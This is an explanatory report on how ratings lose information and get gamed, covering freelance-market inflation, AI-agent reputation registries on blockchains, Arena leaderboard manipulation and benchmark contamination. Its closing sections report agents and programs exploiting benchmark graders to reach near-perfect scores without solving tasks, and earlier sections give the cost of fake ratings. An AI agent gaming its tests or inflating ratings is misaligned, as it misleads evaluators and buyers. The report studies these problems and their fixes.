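Ratings can lose information even if nobody fakes them. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) examines a large online labour market in which employers and freelancers rate each other. Its data cover more than five million transactions over more than ten years, during which average scores rose. Scores can rise because the work gets better or because raters become more lenient. A 2017 version of the study attributed at least 35 to 45 per cent of the rise to lower standards.

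In their explanation, future employers decide what counts as a bad rating. If most freelancers have 4.8 stars, a freelancer who gets four will lose work. An employer who would once have given four stars for a decent job now gives five to avoid harming the freelancer. That raises the average, which makes 4.8 a worse score than it was and puts more pressure on the next employer to give five.

The best evidence comes from a change in the platform's rules. The platform introduced a new form of feedback that it initially kept private, and employers gave it candidly. When the platform began publishing this feedback, the scores started to climb. This is a before-and-after comparison on one platform, but the timing is hard to explain unless publication caused the rise.

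Even if raters inflate every score by the same amount, the ratings lose information because the scale stops at five stars. Suppose three freelancers deserve 3.5, 4.3 and 4.8 stars, and raters add 0.7 to each. They end up with 4.2, 5 and 5, so the ratings no longer distinguish the second from the third. Raters also differ in leniency, which adds noise.

Filippas and colleagues attribute the pressure to give high ratings to raters' reluctance to harm the person they rate, so protecting raters from retaliation, as eBay did in 2008, would help less here.

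### One average for different tastes

An average of sincere ratings can still mislead if customers want different things, as the buyer who needed a security audit found with agent α. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) tested this with 2,279 online workers in a market without fraud. Each participant received £2.50 and could spend £1.70 of it on one of two quizzes about public figures, which paid £0.45 for each right answer. Those who bought neither kept their money and did a simple counting task. Buyers could then rate their quiz from one to five stars.

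In one version of the market, one of the two quizzes was easier for everyone. In the other version, one quiz suited people over 50 and the other suited people under 30, and nobody between those ages took part. Some participants saw no ratings. Others arrived one at a time in separate markets of 30 people and saw each quiz's average rating and how many people had rated it.

Ratings worked well when everyone found the same quiz easier. In the second half of each market with ratings, 73 per cent of buyers chose the easier quiz, compared with 32 per cent in markets without ratings, and participants earned 14 per cent more. When the best quiz depended on age, ratings did not raise average earnings, although the experiment was large enough to detect a gain of about 10 per cent.

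Ratings changed who earned the money. Young participants earned £0.77 more for each star by which the younger people's quiz was rated above the other. Older participants appear to have earned £0.19 less per star, but this estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The ratings lead depended partly on who happened to arrive first. Bohren and colleagues did not plan this part of the analysis in advance, so it deserves a little more caution than the main results.

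Showing separate ratings from each age group raised earnings by 13 per cent compared with showing a single average. Hiding a quiz's ratings until it had five made no difference to average earnings. Personal recommendations, based on the results of earlier participants, did about as well as separate ratings.

The quizzes had neutral names and participants knew little else about them, so the gains are probably larger than they would be in a market where customers have other information. Tastes also divided unusually cleanly by age group, and a marketplace that wants to split its ratings has to know which difference between customers matters.

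### How many grades buyers need

Buyers may need much less precision than a score such as 4.73 suggests. Hopenhayn and Saeedi (2026), in *Optimal Simple Ratings*, study ratings that only sort sellers into tiers. For log-concave distributions of quality, a broad family that includes the normal and the uniform, two tiers capture at least half of what the market would gain if everyone knew each seller's exact quality, and five tiers typically capture more than 90 per cent. In the simplest markets, the best cut-offs come from k-means clustering, a statistical method that makes the members of each group as alike as possible.

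Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A cut-off at 50 creates two tiers, with averages of 25 and 75, that account for 75 per cent of the variance in quality. Five equal tiers account for 96 per cent. If the only cut-off is at 10, nine in ten sellers are in the top tier, and the two tiers account for 27 per cent of the variance.

Inflated star ratings resemble the last case because the scale has many levels, but almost all sellers are rated near the top. A platform could reserve its top tier for the best fifth of sellers. Lenient ratings could not then enlarge the tier, though they would still make it harder to tell which sellers belong there. The results also assume that sellers are placed in the tier they deserve, which gaming near a cut-off can prevent.

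### What carries over to software agents

The findings about sellers should apply best to agents, because the people and companies that operate agents respond to the same incentives. Faking reviews may even be cheaper for them. Suppose an agent's job sells for $25, costs $1 in computing time and carries the fees from the Amazon example. A refunded five-star review then costs about $5.40, and one extra job earns $22, enough to pay for four such reviews. Requiring proof that a client paid for the job would therefore do little to stop operators from praising their own agents. It would better protect rivals from fake bad reviews, since an attacker would have to pay a competitor the full price of a job for each one.

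The hotel results suggest that operators with many agents will post fewer fake ratings, but only if one exposed fake damages all of their agents. The later correction on Amazon depended on customers recognizing bad products, and buyers of security audits often cannot recognize a bad audit.

The problem with averages and the arithmetic of tiers are the same whoever gives the ratings. Separate ratings may be easier to produce for agents than for quizzes, because client software can record what kind of job it ordered.

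Other findings depend on how much time people are willing to spend. Only about half of eBay's buyers left feedback in the period Resnick and colleagues describe, whereas 97 per cent of quiz buyers did when the request appeared right after the task. Client software could rate every job with almost no effort, so a rebate for feedback would add few ratings. An operator could still signal quality, as Taobao's merchants did with rebates, by promising to let every client publish its test results, good or bad. Client software could also read each complaint as well as the total, if its developers build it to do so.

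The effects of guilt and fear of retaliation on ratings are harder to predict. A program that grades work against a fixed checklist won't raise a score to spare someone's feelings. But a language model trained on human writing may have learned human leniency, and if agents rate each other, the company behind a client may worry about getting a bad rating in return. A registry could measure these effects by collecting some ratings privately and comparing them with the ratings the same clients post publicly.

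## Client ratings of AI agents on open registries

ERC-8004 registries publish every rating they receive, so researchers can study how clients rate AI agents in practice. The registries have run on Ethereum since 29 January 2026, and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, since early February. A blockchain is a shared database that many computers keep and nobody can edit alone. People and programs write to it from a wallet, an account that costs almost nothing to open and has no name attached, and they pay a small fee called gas for each entry.

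### What the registries record

The standard defines three registries, for identity, reputation and validation. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token and a link to a file that describes the agent and lists where clients can reach it. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that the token identifies an entry, not the business behind it. An operator can therefore abandon a badly rated agent and register another.

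Each feedback record in the reputation registry has a number, up to two tags for what the number measures, and sometimes a link to a longer file with evidence such as proof of payment. Clients can revoke a rating, but it stays visible and is marked as revoked. The validation registry is for verdicts from independent checkers, who might run a job again with their own money at stake. Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of it on the three blockchains, so for now buyers have only the ratings.

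QuickNode, which runs a website for browsing the registries, says in its guide *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) that anyone with a wallet can rate an agent except its owner and those the owner has authorised to manage it. Under an earlier Ethereum draft, an agent had to give each client permission first. This would have kept out strangers with a grudge, but an operator could have given permission to its own spare wallets, and the draft stated that Sybil attacks would remain possible.

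The standard has no official score. Its first draft, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), left scoring to outside services so that rating firms, auditors and insurers could each use their own methods. In the developers' discussion thread, also titled *ERC-8004*, the designers argued that people would always combine many ratings and weight them by who gave them, which is hard to do on a blockchain. One participant added that a single official score would encourage monopoly. Another argued that trust depends on who is trusting whom and for what job, as the example of agents α and β shows. The designers also considered requiring proof of payment but decided against it because some services are free and some clients pay elsewhere or in bundles.

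The contract offers one summary, a plain average. Anyone who requests it must list the reviewers to include and can also choose the tags.

### What Xiong and colleagues measured

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
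| Agents with a valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
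| Median cost of giving one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

They set four conditions for a score that buyers can trust. The ratings in an average must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few dishonest reviewers must not be able to move the average at will. Each rating must come from a real transaction between client and agent. Manipulating a score must cost more than it earns. The registries met none of these conditions.

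Many of the rated agents may not exist as services. On Base, 11,800 of them (41 per cent) had no link to a description file when data collection ended, so a client could not have learned from the registry what these agents did.

### Ratings on different scales

Reviewers decide for themselves what their numbers mean. On Base, 732 records report an agent's revenue, with an average of about 1,640, and a plain average would count these as ratings. Even ratings with the same tag may not be comparable. On Ethereum, the 19 ratings tagged "review" had a median of 4 and a maximum of 100, apparently because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one.

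Xiong and colleagues also compared the scores of agents that claimed to be listed on two blockchains. The correlation between the two scores was 0.05 for the 159 agents on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and 0.14 for the 28 on both Ethereum and Base. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. Nearly all of the 159 scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to compare, and reviewers on different blockchains often rate different things. Still, neither score helps predict the other, which counts against both as measures of quality.

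### How many false ratings it takes

The contract accepts numbers up to 10³⁸ in either direction, so a single rating can move a plain average to any value. If an agent has *n* ratings averaging *a*, one more rating of (*n* + 1)*t* − *na* changes the average to *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

A service that computes scores can prevent this by ignoring numbers outside a fixed range. If the highest permitted rating is *M*, the number of top ratings needed to lift the average to *t* is

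*n*(*t* − *a*) / (*M* − *t*),

rounded up. The existing ratings fall short of the target by *n*(*t* − *a*) in total, and each top rating makes up *M* − *t* of the shortfall. An agent with 10 ratings averaging 80 needs 10 more ratings of 100 to reach 90. With 100 honest ratings it would need 100, so honest ratings raise the cost of an attack only in proportion to their number. And most agents have few. For tags that seem to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one top rating to reach 90, and between 68 and 88 per cent of agents needed five or fewer.

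Lowering a score is even easier, because honest averages are usually near the top of the scale. Two ratings of zero would bring the same agent from 80 to below 70. An operator therefore needs only a fifth as many ratings to take ten points from a rival as to add ten to its own agent.

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or with a mean that leaves out the extremes. To control a median completely, an attacker needs about as many ratings as there are honest ones. But the protection this gives an agent depends on the target and on how much the honest ratings vary.

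| Ten honest ratings, averaging 80 | Target | Ratings of 100 needed to lift the mean | Ratings of 100 needed to lift the median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 80 | 85 | 4 | 10 |
| All 80 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| All 80 | 95 | 30 | 11 |
| Five of 70, five of 90 | 90 | 10 | 1 |

The median is better against small exaggerations when honest reviewers agree, but worse against large ones because it jumps to 100 once false ratings outnumber honest ones. When honest reviewers are split, one false rating can move it from the middle to the upper group. So the median reliably stops a single absurd rating from distorting the score, but limiting the range of allowed ratings already does that.

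Another recommendation is to limit how much each reviewer can contribute. One wallet on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times. With a limit of one rating per wallet, the same campaign would have needed 1,181 wallets, which would have cost more in fees and left a clearer trail.

### The price of a false rating

The median agent needs only one top rating to reach 90, so the attack costs no more than the fee for one rating, apart from setting up a wallet. To estimate what was at stake, Xiong and colleagues added up the payments that agents on Base had received through x402, a protocol that software uses to pay for web services. The median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of a rating, and the mean was $16.74.

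A false rating, though, earns the operator only the extra sales that the higher score attracts, not the agent's past income. On $0.70 of sales, a rating that costs $0.0027 covers its cost if it raises sales by about 0.4 per cent, ignoring the cost of doing the extra work. So the attack is probably still profitable, although for most agents the profit would be less than a dollar. Xiong and colleagues did not examine whether false ratings had cost anyone money.

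The fee is also the same for good agents and bad ones. Any operator can buy a rating for a fraction of a cent, so a rating is close to cheap talk, even though it is signed by a wallet and stored permanently on a blockchain.

Nearly all the ratings came without evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. This doesn't prove they were false, because a client may have used a free service or paid in another way. Some reviewers appear to be automated monitors that check whether an agent responds or how risky it is, and they have no reason to pay. But during the period only 6.2 per cent of reviewers on Base made any payment of the kind x402 uses, so few of them can have been ordinary paying customers.

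An operator can get around a rule that requires proof of payment by paying its own agent from a second wallet, much like the refunded purchases on Amazon. It loses only the fees. The rule makes a false rating expensive only if some of the money goes to a party the operator does not control, such as a marketplace that takes a share.

### Tracing reviewers to a common funder

A new wallet is empty and cannot pay gas fees, so someone usually has to send it its first coins. Xiong and colleagues looked up who had first funded each reviewer's wallet, then who had funded that funder, and so on. They treated reviewers whose money led back to the same wallet as one possible campaign, even if the reviewers were on different blockchains.

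The rule can mislabel honest reviewers. If ten strangers withdraw their first coins from the same cryptocurrency exchange, all ten may appear to have the same funder. The same could happen when a company sets up wallets for its staff or a platform gives new users a few coins for transaction fees. Tracing the money back several steps increases the risk, because more wallets share a distant source than an immediate one. Xiong and colleagues ignored smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders, but exchanges often pay from ordinary wallets, and the study did not estimate how many honest reviewers the rule mislabels. Applying the rule to a random sample of Base wallets that never rated anyone would help test this. If most of those wallets also shared funders, the figure of 90.6 per cent would mean little.

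The rule can also miss campaigns. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets through a smart contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction.

The largest groups of reviewers were almost certainly coordinated. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewers who gave 21,863 ratings to 312 agents, and 73 per cent of these ratings were exactly 70. This group supplied about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain. But coordinated ratings don't always raise an agent's score. Xiong and colleagues took agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings and recalculated their scores without the flagged ones. The median agent's score fell by 11 points on Ethereum, rose by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed on Base.

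A campaign to promote agents should have raised scores, so the case for deliberate inflation is strongest on Ethereum, especially among agents there with a valid file and a declared service, which clients might hire. Flagged reviewers had rated 81 per cent of these agents, and removing those ratings lowered the median score by 15.9 points among agents that still had ratings. On Base, flagged reviewers rated nearly every kind of agent equally often, including those without a description file, which looks more like a program working through a list than an attempt to promote agents.

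On Base, the rule flagged 92.6 per cent of ratings with proof of payment, the same share as for ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the proofs are worthless because nobody checks them. However, 669 ratings on Base cite an x402 payment that did take place, and all but one of these payments went to a single marketplace's escrow account, which holds a client's money until the job is done. Reviewers may have copied the payment references, or operators may have hired their own agents. But the rule may also have flagged real customers, for example because the marketplace supplied their first coins.

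### Scores that extra identities cannot raise

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman asked in 2005 whether any way of computing scores could make false identities useless. They treated ratings as a network with links from raters to those they rate, and called any rule that turns the network into scores a reputation function. Such a function is Sybil-proof if nobody can get a better score by splitting into several identities, and symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and not on who the parties are. They proved that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score.

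The proof works because an attacker can copy the whole network. Suppose 1,000 parties rate one another and the best of them scores 95. The attacker creates 1,000 false identities and has them repeat the original ratings among themselves. One false identity has the same position in the copy as the best party has in the original, so a symmetric function must give both the same score. Means, medians and counts of customers are symmetric when they include everyone.

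The result does not rule out scores that start from a particular party, such as the buyer. Cheng and Friedman showed that some of these are Sybil-proof, including one based on maximum flow, the most that can pass from one point of a network to another when each link has a limited capacity. In an example from *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), two links with a capacity of 10 each lead from honest agents to a dishonest one. The dishonest agent can create more identities and give the links between them a capacity of 1,000, but the total flow reaching them from the honest side cannot exceed 20. *AgentValve* uses this limit to cap how much clients can lose.

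*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to payments instead of ratings. Suppose a buyer has paid $10 to a translation service, and another customer has paid the same service $4 and an unfamiliar agent $7. The flow along this route is the smallest of the three amounts, so the unfamiliar agent scores 4 for this buyer. The agent's operator could invent the other customer and the $7 payment, but it would have to pay a real $4 to the translation service, which would keep the money. The score cannot exceed the $10 the buyer has spent, however many customers the operator invents.

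Ramji and colleagues tested the approach on 66 million x402 payments from March to August 2026. The strict version often gives many agents the same score, so they also tried looser ones. In the best of these, the top-ranked provider was the one the buyer tried next for 23.6 per cent of buyers, compared with 3.7 per cent when providers were ranked by number of customers. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, the cost of manipulating the ranking was 20 per cent of what those buyers spent, compared with 0.9 per cent for a standard method that recommends whatever similar customers have bought.

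The sums behind these percentages are small, since the average buyer in the data spent about $37. The test shows only that the ranking predicts where buyers will spend money, and buyers can be wrong about quality. A buyer with no payment history sees no scores, and a good new agent gets none if its few customers share no provider with the buyer. The guarantee assumes that the attacker owns none of the services the buyer already pays, so a patient attacker could get around it by first running one of those services honestly.

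### Leaving the filtering to others

In Ethereum's draft of ERC-8004, the designers describe their contribution as making the signals public in a common format, and they expect others to build reputation systems that filter by reviewer. They never claimed that a plain average of all ratings would be reliable. Filtering is consistent with Cheng and Friedman's theorem, because a buyer who counts only reviewers it has reason to trust is not using a symmetric function. Public data also make abuse easier to study than it was on Amazon, because Xiong and colleagues could trace every reviewer remotely.

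But filtering cannot supply honest ratings. Without the flagged reviewers, 87 per cent of rated agents on Base have no ratings left. Those on Ethereum keep more of their ratings, but they had only two each on average before filtering. OB-David found in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* that by 9 June 2026 about 95 per cent of the agents registered on Ethereum had no feedback from any client, and only 35 had feedback from more than four clients. Registrations keep growing, and Zhang and colleagues put the total at more than 550,000 by October.

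A filter also needs a list of reliable reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that the services meant to rate reviewers did not yet exist. Identifying reviewers also reduces their privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* notes that anyone can link a client's ratings and infer how the client works or trades. A company that wants to hide which agents it hires therefore has a reason not to leave ratings, and such companies may well be the customers whose opinions would be most useful.

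QuickNode's website counts only ratings between 0 and 100 that have not been revoked and carry an approved tag. This filters out the revenue figures and single absurd numbers. The site also gives less weight to feedback from wallets with a thin history, which should stop the crudest attacks, but a history is cheap to produce. At Base's median fee for a rating, 30 transactions cost about eight cents, and the operator can reuse the wallet for other agents. Ratings from honest new clients also get less weight, and those clients may not think it worth eight cents to avoid this.

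If many services filter ratings in different ways, an operator has no single score to target, and each score brings in less business. This protection will weaken if most buyers settle on one service.

### How software buyers use ratings

The damage from a false rating depends on how much weight buyers give it. In the shopping experiments described earlier, including those in ACES, the test environment used in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, ratings influenced some models' choices far more than others'. An operator that knows which model a client uses could therefore predict how much a better score would help its agent get chosen.

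Factors other than ratings also influence which agent a buyer chooses. In 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where customers' agents choose among agents that represent businesses. All the models tested tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. Some businesses invented credentials or boasted of satisfied customers, which swayed some smaller models but had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may behave differently, but a buyer that takes the first offer gives operators more reason to speed up their replies than to raise their ratings. Neither change improves the agent's work.

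It is unknown whether software buyers consult the live registries. OB-David found that most feedback on Ethereum comes from ordinary wallets and that registered agents rarely rate one another, but a program can also control an ordinary wallet. More active agents had higher adjusted reputations, which OB-David attributes mainly to more chances to receive feedback. A direct test would give randomly chosen clients' software access to the ratings, then compare which agents the software hires with and without access and how well those agents do the work.

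## Leaderboard and benchmark scores

An operator can post a score of 100 for its own agent on an open registry, but not on a leaderboard. Arena's voters don't know which models they are judging, and a program usually grades the work on a benchmark. Most entries are language models rather than finished agents, but buyers may well judge an agent by the model inside it. Developers have found several other ways to raise these scores.

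### From votes to ratings

If Arena ranked models by their share of wins, a model that happened to face weak opponents would look too good. It therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank sports players. Each model gets a rating, and the gap between two ratings determines how often one should beat the other. In the version that Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, describe, a model that leads another by *d* points wins with probability

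1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

On Arena, a lead of 100 points over another model means winning 64 per cent of the votes between the two, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51 per cent of them. Arena chooses the ratings that make the votes it received most probable, and counts a tie as half a win for each model.

The method can compare models that voters never saw side by side. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76 per cent of the time. This works only if voters keep asking for similar things. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated four models on two kinds of task, one more common at first and the other more common later. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final order, because its record came mostly from the first kind of task. The study also found that 205 of Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although the site's code listed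 only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

Ratings also contain sampling error. For a model evenly matched with opponents whose ratings are well established, the formula implies a standard error of about 347/√*v* points after *v* votes. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires to list a model.

### Publishing only the best result

Suppose a developer privately tests several equally good variants of a model and releases the one with the highest rating. If the rating errors are normally distributed, the highest-rated of ten variants will on average score 1.5 standard errors above its true rating, and the highest-rated of 27 will score 2.0 standard errors above.

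| Equally good variants tested | Standard errors gained | Points gained, 1,000 votes each | Points gained, 3,000 votes each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 | 14 |

The first few extra variants bring most of the benefit. Going from 27 to 50 adds only two or three points.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper with many authors from the AI company Cohere, reports a test of this on the live site. The same model, entered twice under different labels, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between the two results. LMArena, as Arena was then called, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can choose to publish the higher of two noisy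 results gains from the noise.

Variants usually differ in quality, however, so part of the gain from picking the highest-scoring one is real. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the votes add random error with a standard deviation of 11. The highest-scoring of ten variants will appear to be about 35 points above the average variant. On average, 27 of those points are a real difference in rating and 8 are luck, so its lead would shrink to about 27 points with new votes.

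This explains most of the disagreement over how much private testing helps. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulated the practice and put the gain at about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators objected that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers had simply chosen. The operators simulated identical variants instead and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require a standard deviation of about 27 points, several times the error from 3,000 votes. The larger figures can therefore be right only if the variants really differ, in which case much of the gain reflects those differences rather than luck.

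The operators consider such gains harmless because they see helping developers find their best model as part of a leaderboard's job. That defence would be fair if votes measured only quality, but voters also reward styles they enjoy, and new votes don't remove a lead gained that way.

### Who got the tests and the data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* covered two million votes from January 2024 to April 2025. In the months before Meta released Llama 4, the researchers counted 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. LMArena denied favouring anyone. It pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine variants for Cohere itself. An open rule can still produce unequal use if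 large companies have more variants to submit and smaller ones don't realise they may submit several.

Testing also gives developers data, because they see the requests that visitors send to their models. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received about 30 per cent. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of requests rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. Old requests are useful because visitors repeat some of them. In January, visitors sent 7.3 per cent of the December 2024 requests again, word for word.

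To find out how much such data help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena's visitors. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
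| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The study's headline gain of 112 per cent is the rise from 23.5, the score of the copy trained without Arena data, to 49.9. The best copy only matched Llama-3.1-8B. Neither copy trained with Arena data improved on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result is not direct evidence about human votes. By the rating formula, the same change in win rate would equal about 200 points on Arena, but nobody has shown a gain that large there. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that training on one audience's requests can raise a model's score with that audience without changing its general knowledge. A developer with more of the data is then better able to game the score.

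### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Willison's *Llama 4* quotes the announcement, which gave an LMArena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version", putting that version in second place. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), it dropped to fifth when LMArena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the votes along with the answers, which showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted replies with many emoticons. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

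Neighbouring models had similar scores, so a difference of 30 places makes the gap look larger than it was. The main problem was that the rated model was an experimental version, different from the one users could download. More votes would have made the experimental version's score more precise without giving users any more information about the downloadable version.

LMArena said that Meta should have made clear it had customised the model to please voters. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had labelled the entry "experimental" but didn't say that the results did not apply to the downloadable version. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

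Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is another way of publishing only the best result. If one variant is best at coding and another at conversation, a table with the top score for each shows a combination of scores that no single model achieved.

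### The rules in 2026

Arena's policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had proposed publishing a score for every variant and limiting how many can be tested, for example to three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal, and it still shares conversations from these tests with the developers.

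Other changes deal with luck and swapped models. In its 2025 reply, LMArena planned to mark a score as provisional only if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. The broader rule it introduced that September covers every model tested anonymously before release, but sets no number of votes. If Arena adds the new votes to the old ones, it reduces the effect of luck without removing it. A lucky gain of 22 points from 1,000 votes would still be worth about 7 points after 2,000 more.

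A developer that wants a score listed before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the entry if the two differ. This rule addresses what went wrong with Llama 4. A developer can still tune a model to please voters, as long as it releases the same model everywhere.

Arena has also had to correct scores that nobody had gamed. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that voters in one type of session favoured the answer on the left, and Arena now adjusts for this. On Arena's agent leaderboard, one score measured how quickly an agent recovered after a failed command, so an agent whose commands never failed got no credit. In October 2026, Arena replaced it with the number of failures per command, and many models changed rank. The earlier score was a poor guide for buyers looking for reliable agents.

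### How few votes can move a rank

Min and colleagues simulated vote manipulation using about 1.7 million past votes, to avoid disturbing the live site. An attacker who votes only when their own model appears could need more than 10,000 attempts to move it up a single place, because the site has more than 190 models and any one appears in only about 1 per cent of comparisons. The ratings depend on one another, so a vote between two other models also shifts the target's position slightly. Simulated attackers who used every vote could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. The attack requires recognising models from their answers. Min and colleagues warned the operators in September 2024, and a year later the site began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns.

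Changing very few votes can change which model ranks first on Chatbot Arena. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes could do so. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) also looked at adding and reversing votes. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, reversing three well-chosen ones or adding nine was enough to change the leader.

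These are worst cases, in which the researchers could pick the most influential votes from the whole record. An outsider can't reverse other people's votes or choose which models to compare. Another test came closer to an attacker's position by presenting pairs of models one at a time. In that test, moving a model into or out of a top group took an average of 74 votes across several datasets, all much smaller than Arena's full record.

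A change of leader after three votes also means that the top two models were practically tied. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that it took about 13 times as many changes, on average, to put one model ahead of another by more than the margin of error. A buyer who picks the wrong one of two tied models loses almost nothing. But the developer in first place gets the publicity, and people who bet on the ranking win or lose money depending on which model is first. Listing statistically tied models as equals would reduce the reward for changing a few votes without hiding information buyers need.

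Expert raters seem to make rankings more robust. On MT-Bench, a smaller comparison with expert raters and carefully written questions, changing the leader required reversing 46 of 3,355 votes, or 1.4 per cent. Huang and colleagues also found MT-Bench more robust and attributed this to its raters and questions. They found no consistent difference in robustness between rankings based on public votes and those based on AI judges.

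### Leaked questions and unearned passes

Benchmarks don't depend on voters' tastes, but their fixed questions can leak into training data. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point out that MMLU draws on practice tests for American medical licensing and graduate admission exams, and that the mathematics benchmark MATH comes from contests published online. Developers train language models on web pages, so a model may have seen the answers without anyone intending it. Developers can also choose training material that resembles a test. Several studies found that models that did well on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did significantly worse when researchers altered the questions.

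Leakage of test answers distorts a ranking when it affects some models more than others. Suppose one model has memorised a fifth of the answers and can solve 60 per cent of the remaining tasks. It scores 68 per cent and beats a model that has memorised nothing and can solve 65 per cent of all the tasks.

An agent that can run commands may also be able to interfere with its own test. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, April 2026) reports on a program that solved no tasks but scored 100 per cent on six of eight agent benchmarks, about 98 per cent on a seventh, GAIA, and 73 per cent on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes BenchJack, a system that automatically searches benchmarks for exploitable flaws. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on most of the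 benchmarks without completing a task.

A bad agent can get a top score on these tests with almost no effort, and in Spence's terms, no threshold on the scale would then separate it from a good one. This doesn't show that the published scores are false, because BenchJack searches for flaws with knowledge of the benchmark that an ordinary test-taker may lack, and the audits show what an agent could do, not what the agents on the leaderboards did. But a buyer who sees only the percentage can't tell whether an agent solved the tasks or exploited flaws in the test.

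Many of the flaws are fixable. On four benchmarks without fatal design errors, BenchJack's repairs cut the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100 per cent to under 10 per cent. Three rounds of repairs closed every known gap in OSWorld and in WebArena, a web-browsing test. Graders can also be too strict. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites an audit that found test suites can reject correct solutions, so a good agent may lose points for solving a task in an unexpected way.

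Organisers can also inspect what each agent did. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, language models read every attempt behind the leaderboard, and people check each suspected case of cheating against the agent's commands. An attempt to cheat counts even if it was blocked or the agent later undid it. The benchmark's makers publish the cases with the scores the agents received, and list 11 borderline ones separately. Buyers can therefore examine the cases behind a total score and disagree with the verdicts.

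### Tests that nobody else can see

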